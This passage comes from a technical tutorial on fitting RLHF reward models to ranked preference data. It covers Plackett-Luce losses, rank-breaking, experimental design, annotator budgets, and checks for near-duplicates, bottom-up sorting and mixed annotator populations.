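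For two responses with feature lists x and x′, let z = x − x′. Each set S contributes a matrix M(S), the sum of zzᵀ over all the pairs in S. If π(S) is the share of questions that use S, the design maximises

log det V, where V = the sum of π(S) M(S) over all sets S.

The determinant is large only if every direction in the feature space gets some coverage. A design that maximises the determinant is called D-optimal, and it makes the joint uncertainty about the feature weights as small as possible.

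In a small example with pairs, each response is either short or long and either plain or technical, coded as A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (1, 1). Asking about all six pairs equally often gives a determinant of 0.44. Asking only about A against D and B against C gives a determinant of 1, because the two responses in each question then differ in both features. Asking about all six pairs equally would take 50% more answers to reach the same precision.

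The Frank-Wolfe method finds such a design in small steps:

1. Start with some distribution over the sets, such as the equal one.
2. Give each set a score, the sum of zᵀV⁻¹z over its pairs. The score is high if the set tests directions that the current design covers poorly.
3. Find the set with the highest score and move some of the design's weight to it, choosing the amount that increases log det V most.
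4. Repeat until no set's score is noticeably higher than the number of features.

In the example, the pairs A–D and B–C both start with a score of 3, while the other four pairs score 1.5. If the method picks A–D, the best step gives it a quarter of the total weight and raises the determinant from 0.44 to 0.50. The score of B–C then rises to 4, so the method picks it next.

Step 3 is impractical when there are trillions of sets. In DopeWolfe, Thekumparampil and colleagues score only a random sample of sets at each iteration and reuse earlier matrix calculations. For sets of three from a hundred answers, 1,000 iterations took about 27 minutes on a large server, and they report that about 100 iterations usually gave similar results.

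They tested DopeWolfe on three question-answering datasets, using between 100 and 1,000 simulated Plackett-Luce rankings of two or three options. It put fewer pairs in the wrong order than choosing sets at random or by clustering. On the Nectar dataset, they report that it reduced the number of rankings needed by about a factor of ten. In a second experiment, they took the feedback from stored rankings of a hundred passages per question, and DopeWolfe again did better than random selection. Neither experiment collected new rankings from people, so the results don't show whether the selected sets were harder or slower to rank.

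The objective also doesn't account for how predictable an answer is. If long, technical responses are much better than short, plain ones, nearly everyone prefers D to A, and the comparison provides little information despite its high score. Thekumparampil and colleagues limit this problem by assuming that the feature vectors and the vector of feature weights each have a length of at most 1. Utilities then differ by at most 2, and a comparison with that gap still provides 42% as much information as one between equally good responses. Real reward scores can differ by much more. An engineer could use early answers to remove the most lopsided sets, and adaptive methods such as M-AUPO update their choice of questions throughout data collection.

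### A worked budget

Suppose a project can pay for annotators to read 3,600 responses. The table shows what the project gets from each format if the responses to a prompt are equally good. The third column assumes equal care at every rank. The fourth assumes that λ = 0.5 after the first choice and that the analyst knows this. The last column gives the number of comparisons an efficient annotator needs in the worst case.

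| Format | Questions | Worth in random pairs, equal care | Worth in random pairs, λ = 0.5 after first choice | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Best of four | 900 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 2,700 |
| Top two of four | 900 | 2,550 | 1,650 | 3,600 |
| Full order of four | 900 | 3,450 | 1,875 | 4,500 |
| Full order of nine | 400 | 4,937 | 1,768 | 7,600 |

With equal care, full rankings are clearly better, and rankings of nine are best. With λ = 0.5, their advantage almost disappears. If reading a response takes a minute and a comparison takes 15 seconds, pairs provide the equivalent of about 27 random pairs per hour. Full rankings of four provide about 44 with equal care and 24 with λ = 0.5. If we ignore comparison time, a full ranking of four beats two pairs when λ is above 0.46, and a top-2 ranking does when λ is above 0.61.

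The formats also cover different numbers of prompts. If every question uses a new prompt, pairs cover 1,800 and rankings of nine cover 400. A reward model that has to work on unfamiliar prompts may benefit more from varied prompts than from precise utilities on a few. For a first round, full rankings of four are a reasonable compromise, since they cover 900 prompts and the analyst can later drop the lower ranks if they prove unreliable.

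The first round has to be large enough to estimate λ. In Yan and Yoo's simulations with three options and Gumbel noise, the estimate of λ_2 had a standard deviation of 0.35 with 100 rankings and 0.14 with 500. An analyst with 100 rankings could therefore easily confuse a λ of 0.5 with a λ of 1, while 500 would usually be enough to tell them apart. The simulated respondents all ranked the same options. When every prompt has its own responses, the analyst has to estimate λ together with the reward model, which may take more data.

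## Fitting a reward model to ranked answers

A reward model can learn from rankings with the same network and training procedure that engineers use for pairs. Only the loss changes. If v(i) is the score of response i, the loss for a top-k ranking y1, …, yk is the negative logarithm of its Plackett-Luce probability:

L = [log W1 − v(y1)] + [log W2 − v(y2)] + … + [log Wk − v(yk)],

where Wj is again the total weight of the responses that have no place yet at stage j. Training minimises the average of L over all the questions. An untrained model gives four responses nearly equal scores, so all twelve top-2 rankings are about equally likely and the loss starts near log 12, or 2.48.

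### The gradient, response by response

Gradient descent changes each score in whichever direction lowers the loss. The strength of this push on response i is the negative slope of the loss:

−∂L/∂v(i) = (1 if i is ranked, otherwise 0) − the sum of pj(i) over the stages at which i was still available.

Here pj(i) is the model's probability that i wins stage j. Suppose an annotator ranks "A, then B" from four responses that the model scores equally. In the first stage each response has probability 1/4, so the gradient of the log-likelihood is 1 − 1/4 = +0.75 for A's score and −0.25 for each of the others. In the second stage the remaining three have probability 1/3 each, which adds 1 − 1/3 for B and −1/3 for each of C and D. The totals are +0.75 for A, +0.42 for B and −0.58 for each of C and D.

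| Training signal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst (A over D) | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Single-best label (A) | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Top-2 ranking (A, B) | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Full ranking (A, B, C, D) | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

The pushes on the scores in each row add up to zero. A single-best label lowers B's score along with C's and D's, because the annotator passed over all three. If the annotator also names B second, B's score rises instead. The best-against-worst pair leaves the scores of B and C unchanged, although the annotator had to read both answers to find the best and worst.

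The pushes are smaller when the model gives the answer a high probability. If the model has learned weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D, the answer "A, then B" produces pushes of +0.60, +0.20, −0.53 and −0.27 respectively. C now gets a stronger downward push than D because the model gave it a better chance of winning. The less likely answer "D, then C" produces larger pushes of +0.90 for D, +0.58 for C, −0.84 for A and −0.63 for B. An upward push cannot exceed 1, but a downward push can approach the number of stages a response loses, so a careless annotator who puts an excellent response last in a long ranking can distort the fit considerably.

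A network cannot change its scores independently because they all depend on the same parameters. The chain rule multiplies each response's push by the slope of its score with respect to the parameters and adds the results. Training software does this automatically, so calculating the pushes by hand is mainly useful for checking the code. If the later choices are noisier, each stage's push must also include that stage's scale λ. The same loss can also train a policy directly, using scores computed from the policy's own probabilities.

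### Splitting a ranking into pairs

The main alternative is rank-breaking, which replaces a ranking with pairwise comparisons and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to them as if they were independent. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, gives both losses as ways to train a reward model on ordered lists.

The choice of pairs matters. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) defines a uniform breaking, which uses every implied pair with equal weight, and a position-k breaking, which pairs the option in place k with every option below it. Each position corresponds to one stage of the ranking. For "A, then B", position 1 gives A over B, A over C and A over D, and position 2 gives B over C and B over D.

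Under the Plackett-Luce model, pairs taken stage by stage give consistent estimates, meaning they approach the true utilities as the number of answers grows. In the first stage, A wins with probability w(A)/W1 and D wins with probability w(D)/W1. Among the answers in which one of these two wins, A therefore beats D in the ratio w(A) to w(D), as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The same ratio holds at any later stage where both remain. Pairs from the same ranking are dependent, which affects how much the estimates vary but doesn't change the value they approach.

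Adjacent pairs do not have this property. Suppose three responses A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, and an analyst keeps only the comparisons of first place with second and second place with third. A should beat C in 80% of comparisons, but the analyst now compares them only when B is not between them. This discards the comparison of A with C from the rankings "A, B, C", which has probability 0.381, and "C, B, A", which has probability 0.048, so the discarded comparisons favour A by 8 to 1. A wins only 73% of the remaining comparisons with C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the adjacent pairs gives A a lead of about 1.07 over C instead of the true 1.39, however many rankings the analyst collects.

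In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues worked out general classes of consistent and inconsistent breakings. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviews gives adjacent pairs as an example of an inconsistent breaking.

Unordered answers can cause the opposite error. If people tick their two favourites out of the same three responses, and the analyst records each ticked response as beating the unticked one, A beats C in 85% of the recorded comparisons between them, which exaggerates A's lead. Summing over the possible orders of the ticked responses avoids this bias.

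Stage-by-stage pairs are also consistent only because the Plackett-Luce model keeps the odds between two options fixed. In the earlier example with normal noise, B's chance of beating C fell from 0.76 to about 0.64 once A had won with a total of 0. Second-stage pairs would therefore understate B's lead. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) cites a later result by Azari Soufiani and colleagues that random utility models in general have no consistent breaking.

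### What splitting costs

Rank-breaking loses precision because it gives the stages the wrong weights. A stage with m remaining options produces m − 1 pairs. When the scores are equal, the combined gradient from these pairs is m/2 times the gradient from that stage in the full likelihood. In a full ranking of nine responses, the first stage therefore counts 4.5 times as much as it does in the likelihood, while the last stage, a choice between two responses, counts the same in both.

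When the responses are equally good, the information lost by using all the implied pairs can be calculated exactly. The loss is about 2% for a top-2 ranking of four, 6% for a full ranking of four, as already found, and 12% for a full ranking of nine. It approaches 25% as full rankings get longer. Dividing the weight of each stage's pairs by m removes the loss in this case. When the responses differ in quality, the best weights also depend on the utilities.

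The early reason to accept such losses was speed. Azari Soufiani and colleagues report that their pair-based algorithms ran significantly faster than a standard method for maximising the full likelihood. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) tested a data-adapted breaking on sushi rankings and on the Jester dataset of joke ratings. In both cases, its errors were smaller than those of Azari Soufiani and colleagues' method. In a broader comparison on the sushi data that included the full likelihood, the data-adapted breaking did slightly worse than the other methods on a measure of rank correlation. Speed matters much less for a language model, because running the network on each response takes far longer than computing either loss.

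Splitting a ranking into pairs can lose much more information when the answers contain unordered groups. If an annotator ticks A and B as the best two of four, no single response has beaten all the others, and the exact probability is a sum over the possible orders, which is slow to compute for large groups. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* proposes a setting, M, that limits the size of the groups the algorithm handles. With M = 1, the method reduces to ordinary pairwise breaking, which is fast and consistent but leaves the information from larger groups unused. The paper describes this as a significant loss of accuracy. Raising M recovers some of that information but takes more computation.

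For fully ordered answers, Zhu and colleagues proved that both estimators converge to the true parameters when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the Plackett-Luce model is correct. Of their two error bounds, only the one for the full likelihood grows with ranking length, and they attribute this growth to a loose proof.

Their simulation supports that explanation. They drew three-dimensional feature vectors and a true parameter vector at random, simulated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine options, and fitted both estimators. Both estimators' errors fell with more rankings. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine options than with four. The simulated rankings came from the model that the estimators assumed, and the features were fixed, unlike those of most reward models.

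Zhu and colleagues also showed that converging estimates do not guarantee a good policy. They constructed a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large the dataset is. This happens because responses that the data rarely covers can score too high by chance. A pessimistic version of the method lowers each response's score according to how uncertain it is, and the expected reward it loses shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons. Switching to a ranking loss does not solve the problem, since a pair is already a ranking of two responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for drifting from the initial policy has a similar effect to pessimism.

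### From InstructGPT to Starling

Early RLHF projects tried more than one feedback format. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators chose the best of four responses. The researchers agreed with each other on the best response only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired annotators 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summarisation. A later summarisation project asked annotators to compare pairs of responses.

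For InstructGPT, OpenAI went back to larger sets of answers to collect comparisons faster. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors produced the training data. The rankings covered about 33,000 training prompts. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and started from a language model that the team had already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The team also tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters, but its training could be unstable.

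The model tended to overfit after seeing the data just once, so shuffling the implied pairs into one dataset made it overfit by repeating the same responses. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass could update the model on the same text eight times.

With each prompt's pairs kept together, the model made a single update from the whole ranking. This also took less computation, because the network computed each response's score once and reused it in every pair. A ranking of nine responses needed nine forward passes, rather than separate passes for each of its 36 comparisons. Validation accuracy and loss both improved considerably. The full ranking likelihood has the same advantages, since it also uses all the scores at once.

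Ouyang and colleagues divided each prompt's total loss by its number of pairs. This stops a ranking of nine, with 36 pairs, from counting six times as much as a ranking of four, with 6 pairs. But it gives every prompt the same weight, and a full ranking of nine equally good responses contains about 3.2 times as much information as a full ranking of four. The full likelihood gives the longer ranking more influence without any adjustment. Equal weights per prompt may still make sense if annotators are less reliable on long lists or if the aim is to perform evenly across prompts.

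"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested whether its reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular annotators by dividing them into five groups and training on four at a time. The models predicted the preferences of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so splitting rankings into pairs was good enough to produce a useful reward model. The paper's experiment on overfitting compared two ways of batching pairs, so it remains unknown whether training on the likelihood of the full ranking would have done better.

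The Starling 7B and 34B models used the full likelihood instead. Lambert calls this a K-wise loss and gives the same formula for a complete ranking of K responses that Zhu and colleagues analysed. Once trained, the reward model scores one response at a time, like any other, and the policy's training algorithm is the same whether the reward model was trained on pairs or rankings.

### Experiments with rankings

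In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), learning a reward function from rankings of three options worked as well as learning it from choices of the best of five. The researchers simulated two tasks, driving on a highway and landing a spacecraft on the moon. In each, the true reward was a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from the landing pad. An algorithm generated 25 questions, each with three or five possible movements, and learned either from the complete ranking or only from the favourite. The researchers ran every condition eight times and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights.

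For both set sizes, rankings did significantly better than single choices. The equal-utility calculation predicts an even larger benefit, because a full ranking of three is worth 2.33 random pairs and a best-of-five choice only 1.6. Those values may not apply closely here, since the algorithm chose its questions to be informative and the movements could differ greatly in quality. The answers were also simulated. Palan and colleagues ran a study with 15 people and a physical robot, but the participants gave demonstrations and chose between two movements, so it did not test whether people can rank well. The system took about 45 seconds to generate each question and several participants complained about the wait, which is a practical reason to want fewer questions.

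Another approach gets extra pairs without asking anyone to rank. In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues compare each new robot movement with the best one so far. If A beats B and then C beats A, their algorithm infers that C would beat B and adds that pair to the training data. On average, N comparisons yield nearly 2N pairs. Compared with ordinary pairwise questions, the method raised average reward by 29.0% in simulated locomotion tasks and average success rate by 25.0% in manipulation tasks.

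However, the inferred pairs contain no new judgements, and one mistaken answer can create several wrong pairs. Hwang and colleagues derive the method by assuming that answers always follow the true reward, and they acknowledge that the added pairs are not independent. Some of the improvement may also come from asking about better movements, since each new movement is compared with the current favourite.

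*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, August 2026) compared the full likelihood with rank-breaking on rankings from an AI model. The study trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranked sets of three, four or five snapshots by how close the robot was to completing the task. A reward model learned from these rankings, and the robot's policy learned from the reward model.

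After a warm-up period, the researchers requested four rankings in each of 182 rounds. They fitted each reward model either with the full likelihood or with all the implied pairs (rank-breaking), and also tested a baseline that asked about four separate pairs per round. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts at the end of training, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. In the middle columns, the first number is for the full likelihood and the second for rank-breaking.

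| Task | Rankings of 3 | Rankings of 4 | Rankings of 5 | Separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 74 / 83 | 86 / 84 | 81 / 89 | 89 |
| Close door | 40 / 44 | 48 / 52 | 54 / 47 | 39 |
| Press button | 22 / 36 | 41 / 45 | 26 / 7 | 38 |

The full likelihood had the higher success rate in only three of the nine comparisons. Its average success rate was 52%, compared with 54% for rank-breaking and 55% for separate pairs. Its largest advantage was on the button task with rankings of five, where it succeeded 26% of the time and rank-breaking succeeded 7% of the time. That difference had a p-value of 0.045 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.405 after. None of the other differences was close to significant.

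The abstract is more optimistic, emphasising that in every task at least one ranking size was competitive with or better than the other methods. This compares the best of three results for the full likelihood with a single result for the pairwise baseline. On the drawer task, even the full likelihood's best result, 86%, was below the 89% for separate pairs and the 92% for RL-VLM-F, an existing method that asks the AI model to analyse each pair before judging it.

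The experiment was too small to detect the advantage that theory predicts. For three to five equally good options, the full likelihood should reduce the data needed by only about 4% to 8%, whereas the standard errors in this study were as large as 22 percentage points. More surprisingly, rankings did not clearly outperform separate pairs, even though the rankings covered 12 to 20 snapshots per round and the pairs covered only 8. The AI model may have ranked less accurately when it had more images to compare, or something other than the reward model may have limited the robot's performance.

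When Katkuri and colleagues asked for only one ranking of three per round on the drawer task, average success fell to 49% with the full likelihood and 55% with rank-breaking. Individual runs ranged from 0% to 85% with the full likelihood and from 0% to 100% with rank-breaking. This version was unreliable, but it used only 182 requests to the AI model, compared with 728 for separate pairs.

These results give little reason to expect a large gain from changing the loss alone. In the online learning experiments by Lee and colleagues, splitting rankings into pairs also worked better than using the full likelihood. The full likelihood is still a sensible default for top-k data, because it doesn't require deciding how to choose and weight pairs. An engineer with a working pairwise system could reasonably keep it, as long as all the pairs from a ranking stay together.

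### Failures and how to recognise them

When a reward model overfits to repeated responses, its training loss keeps falling while its loss on new prompts rises, sometimes within the first pass. The engineer has to split the data by prompt before creating pairs. Otherwise the same response can appear in both the training and validation sets, and the model will seem accurate because it has memorised the text. The model can still overfit when each ranking is kept together, because most prompts have only one ranking and a flexible model can reduce its loss on that ranking by moving the scores further and further apart. A steadily widening range of scores with no improvement on new prompts is a good reason to stop training.

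Scores can also drift by a constant for each prompt. The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so training doesn't determine this constant. The drift usually shows up as a change in some prompts' average scores between versions of the model while the validation loss stays the same. It doesn't affect which response is best for a given prompt, but it makes comparisons between prompts meaningless. A filter that keeps every response scoring above 3 might accept all the answers to one prompt and none to another.

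Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their reward model's scores by the same amount so that the human demonstrations averaged 0. This sets the overall level but leaves the differences between prompts. An engineer can remove those by scoring several responses to each prompt and subtracting the average score, but a prompt with uniformly good answers will then look no better than one with uniformly bad answers.

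An invented order among the unranked responses is easy to detect at the start of training. With four equal scores, the loss for a top-2 ranking should be 2.48. A loss of 3.18, or log 24, means that the program is scoring a full ranking. A loss of 2.77, or log 16, means that it has left the first winner in the second stage's denominator. The pushes on the unranked responses, C and D, should both be −0.58, but they will be −0.08 and −1.08 if the program treats their stored order as a ranking. Later in training, the engineer can shuffle the unranked responses and recalculate the loss, which should not change.

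## Checking the sequential choice assumption and choosing another model

A correctly implemented ranking loss can still give misleading scores if people don't choose the way the Plackett-Luce model assumes. The model assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available, that people fill the ranking from the top down, and that everyone shares one set of utilities. Any of these assumptions can fail, and a few rankings sometimes reveal a failure that many single-best labels would not.

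### Near-duplicate responses

Suppose A and B have weights 4 and 3, so B wins 3/7 of the time, or 43%. If we add A′, a copy of A with a few words changed, it also has weight 4, so the model predicts that B's share falls to 3/11, or 27%. But annotators who prefer B to A would also prefer B to A′, so B's share would hardly change, and A and A′ would split the other 57%.

Training on such sets can reverse the scores. If A and A′ each win 2/7 of the single-best labels and B wins 3/7, the fitted weights are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 3, which ranks B above A although most people prefer A. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) produced this reversal in a reward model. Their prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 gave more information. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that led it to choose a GPT-4 answer about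 70% of the time. When each training question contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each question contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, because the three similar answers split 70% of the votes and got about 23% each, less than the 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment shows how the failure can happen, but it used only one prompt and simulated annotators, so it can't establish how common the failure is.

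Xu and colleagues also prove when the reversal occurs in a simple case with two types of response, where each person prefers one type and is indifferent between responses of that type. The reward model scores the popular type lower if the share of people who prefer it is smaller than its average share of the responses in sets that contain both types. If the policy writes the popular type 80% of the time, that average share is 50% for pairs and 66% for sets of four. A type that 60% of people prefer therefore gets the higher score when the reward model is trained on pairs and the lower score when it is trained on sets of four. The problem gets worse when the policy writes mostly popular responses.

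Full rankings would have kept A ahead in the small example. Annotators put A and A′ next to each other, so B finishes first in 3/7 of the rankings and last in 4/7. Fitting the full ranking formula gives B a weight of 0.57 times A's, when the true figure is 0.75. Rank-breaking, which splits the rankings into all their pairs, is safer here than the full likelihood because A finishes above B in 4/7 of the rankings, which gives exactly 0.75.

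The same pattern provides a quick check. The Plackett-Luce model predicts that B lands between A and A′ in 31% of rankings. Under the model, the chance that B never does so in ten rankings is about 2%, so that result would be suspicious. With single-best labels, the analyst has to show one group A and B and another group all three, and needs roughly 100 answers from each to tell whether B's share is 43% or 27% when all three are shown. The simplest remedy is to remove near-duplicates before annotators see them.

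### Sorting from the bottom up

Some people rank a list by discarding the worst option first. Suppose an annotator does this with the four explanations of the blue sky, whose weights w are 4, 3, 2 and 1. At each step, the annotator discards one option with probability proportional to 1/w, until only one remains. The table compares how often each option finishes first.

| Order of choosing | A | B | C | D |
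|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best first | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Worst first | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

D wins only about half as often because it must avoid elimination in three rounds, and it is the option most likely to be eliminated in each. Fitting the usual formula to these first places would give an estimate of 2.16 for A's lead over D instead of 1.39. The pairwise probabilities are the same whether the ranking is built by choosing the best option first or eliminating the worst first, so splitting complete rankings into all their pairs still gives the correct utilities.

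Top-k answers are harder to analyse if people rank by removing the worst response first. The probability of "A, then B" then has to include both orders in which C and D could have been removed, which gives 0.127 + 0.087 = 0.213 instead of the 0.2 for best-first choice. With complete rankings, an analyst can check the direction by fitting the model once to the original rankings and once to the reversed lists with every utility's sign flipped, then comparing how well each fit predicts new rankings. The predictions are usually close, so this takes a lot of data. It is easier to build an interface that asks for the best response, removes it and then asks for the best of the rest.

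### When people disagree

Suppose half the annotators rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A. A might be a playful story about the sky, C a precise account of light scattering, and B something in between. If annotators pick only the best response, half choose A, half choose C and none choose B. A reward model trained on these choices keeps lowering B's score, just as it would if everyone hated B. The top-2 rankings are "A, B" and "C, B", which show that B is everyone's second choice. B may be the safest answer for a user whose taste is unknown, although that depends on how much each group dislikes the other's favourite.

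Pairwise comparisons don't reveal the division either, because every pair splits 50–50, as it would if all the annotators were indifferent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines a similar ambiguity, in which disagreement over pairs may come from lasting differences between people or from forced choices that hide other judgements. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that pairwise data fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly when each response can be given a positive number so that the ratio of any two numbers equals the odds between those responses. For example, if A beats B by 4 to 3 and B beats C by 3 to 2, A must beat C by 2 to 1. In the divided population all the odds are even, so the data would pass a formal test of this condition.

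According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), anonymous preferences are not enough to recover the average utility across users if the users differ. The paper finds that direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a reward model, produces a policy that follows the Borda count instead. The Borda count scores a response by how often it beats the others, so A, B and C tie here.

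Rankings are more informative because a person's first choice is evidence of which group they belong to. Suppose the two groups are noisier, with weights of 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C in one group and 1, 3 and 9 in the other. Across the whole population, B and C tie in a direct comparison. But 90% of people who put A first belong to the group that likes A, so B is their second choice 70% of the time. A single Plackett-Luce model would have to predict the same share for B against C in both cases.

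To check for mixed populations, the analyst can compare the order of B and C among people who ranked A first with the choices of people who saw only B and C. A difference may indicate a mixed population, but similarity between A and B could also produce it, so it helps to look at several answers from each annotator. If annotators have lasting differences in taste, each one should lean the same way across related questions.

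A mixture of Plackett-Luce models represents the groups directly. Each group g has its own utilities and a share α(g) of the population, and the probability of a prefix is

P(y1, …, yk | S) = the sum over groups g of α(g) × Pg(y1, …, yk | S),

where Pg is the ordinary Plackett-Luce formula with group g's utilities. In the noisy example, "A, then B" has probability 0.519 in one group and 0.019 in the other, for an average of 0.269. A program that averages the groups separately at each stage gets 0.385 × 0.5 = 0.192, because it forgets that the person who chose first also chooses second.

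Analysts commonly fit mixtures by expectation-maximisation. They start with rough utilities for each group and calculate the probability that each ranking came from each group. They then refit each group's utilities, weighting the rankings by those probabilities, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

### How long rankings must be to separate the groups

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even rankings of three options cannot tell two populations apart. In one population, half the people rank A, B, C, D and half rank B, A, D, C. In the other, half rank A, B, D, C and half rank B, A, C, D. If annotators see only three of the options at a time, both populations produce the same answers. The populations differ only in whether people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and an annotator reveals this only by ordering all four options.

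Zhao, Piech and Xia began the formal study of this problem in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016). They warned that if different mixtures can produce the same rankings, the voting blocs an algorithm finds may be very different from the real ones. Li and colleagues adapted one of their results to show that a mixture of G groups is not identifiable from rankings of 2G − 1 or fewer options, meaning that no amount of data can distinguish some mixtures from each other. Rankings must therefore include at least four options for two groups and at least six for three.

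Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, extend a positive result from the same 2016 work to questions that each show only part of a larger pool. If people fully rank n options at a time, the groups are identifiable for almost all parameter values as long as their number is at most

⌊(n − 2)/2⌋!,

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Rankings of six are enough for two groups, rankings of eight for six groups and rankings of ten for 24. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't mean that anyone could separate 24 groups in practice.

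Li and colleagues also proved that G groups are identifiable from top-k rankings if people rank at least two options and leave at least G unranked, and the unranked options have distinct scores within each group. Top-2 rankings of four responses can therefore separate two groups. But the proof depends on noise in people's answers. If everyone in the four-option example answered without error, both populations would give only the top-2 rankings "A, B" and "B, A". When people are nearly consistent, only rare answers distinguish the groups, so an analyst may need an enormous dataset.

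The theorem motivates MoPLEx, an algorithm that generates extra responses and places them, unranked, below the ones people ranked. This assumes that the extra responses are worse. On the UltraFeedback dataset, a separate model scored more than 81% of them below the existing responses, so the assumption was often but not always right. People did not judge the extra responses, so part of the evidence for the groups comes from this assumption.

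In tests on UltraFeedback, the groups were four grading criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, that produced different rankings of the same responses. MoPLEx assigned 71% of rankings to the right criterion, compared with about 27% for mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, barely above guessing. It also ordered 75.0% of pairs correctly. Using pairs instead of the ranking formula lowered this to 71.6%, and using a single Plackett-Luce model instead of the mixture lowered it to 65.5%. The standard deviations over three runs were about 2 to 3 points, so the benefit of modelling the groups is clearer than that of the ranking formula.

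Myers and colleagues simulated pairs of experts with different goals for a lunar lander, each of whom ranked six possible flights per question. Over 15 questions, the error of a two-group model fell, while a model with one set of utilities did not improve. The analyst must choose the number of groups in advance, and they suggest fitting the model with several different numbers of groups and comparing the results.

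### Correlated noise and context effects

Correlated noise is a natural way to model near-duplicates. If A and A′ share most of their noise, a person who likes one on a given day likes the other too. Tang and Feng list several random utility models with different noise, including the probit model, with jointly normal noise, and the nested logit, with correlated extreme-value noise. All of them satisfy a simple identity for top-2 rankings:

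P(A, then B | S) = P(B | S without A) − P(B | S).

If B is the best option when A is excluded, then either B is the best of all or only A beats it. The probability that A comes first and B second is therefore the probability that B is best without A, minus the probability that B is best overall. For the blue-sky weights this gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, as before. For exact copies A and A′ competing with B, it gives 3/7 − 3/7 = 0, so B never comes second.

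The nested logit lies between these extremes and puts A and A′ in a nest with a combined weight of (4^(1/ρ) + 4^(1/ρ))^ρ = 4 × 2^ρ. With ρ = 1, the noise is independent and the combined weight is 8. With ρ close to zero, the combined weight is close to 4, almost as if the copies were one option. With ρ = 0.5, B's chance of winning is 3/8.66, or 0.35, and "A, then B" has probability 0.43 − 0.35 = 0.08, about half the Plackett-Luce value.

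The identity also lets an analyst calculate the probability of a two-place prefix from single-best labels, without any rankings. In the divided population, B wins half of its comparisons with C but none of the choices among all three, so "A, then B" must have a probability of 0.5. Single-best labels from the pair and the full set are enough for this calculation. The method does not extend to longer prefixes, because choice probabilities can show how often A and B both finish above C, but not in which order A and B finish. In the four-option example, even single-best labels from every possible set would not distinguish the two populations.

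For longer prefixes under correlated normal noise, the most direct way to estimate a prefix's probability is to simulate rankings, drawing the noise for all options jointly, and count how often the prefix appears. With 10,000 draws, an estimated probability of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.004. Rare prefixes need many more draws, and raw counts are awkward for gradient training because they don't change smoothly with the utilities.

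No random utility model allows an extra option to increase another option's share, because the difference in the identity would then be negative. Real choices can break this rule. A worse version of A may make A look better by comparison, which is the kind of contrast Thurstone worried about. To model it, an analyst can let each utility depend on the set:

v(i | S) = v(i) + the sum of c(i, j) over the other options j in S,

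where c(i, j) is the effect of j's presence on i. Suppose A and B both have utility 0 and the decoy has utility −3 but raises A's utility by 0.5. A's share then rises from 50% to 61%. The probability of a prefix is still a product of stages, with the utilities recalculated each time an option leaves. The analyst has to decide whether responses that already have a place still count as present, since the annotator can usually see them.

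With ten products, there are 90 such effects to estimate. For language models, the bigger difficulty is that an ordinary reward model scores each response separately. A context-dependent model would have to take the whole set as input, and a response's score would change with its competitors.

### The Mallows model with reverse major index distance

Mallows models describe a population by a central consensus ranking and a dispersion φ between 0 and 1. The probability of a ranking at distance d from the central ranking is proportional to φ^d. When φ is close to 0, nearly everyone gives the central ranking, and when φ is close to 1, all rankings are almost equally likely. The ordinary Mallows model measures distance by counting the pairs of items ordered differently from the central ranking. It is convenient for complete rankings but has no comparably simple formula for the probability of a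 choice from a smaller set.

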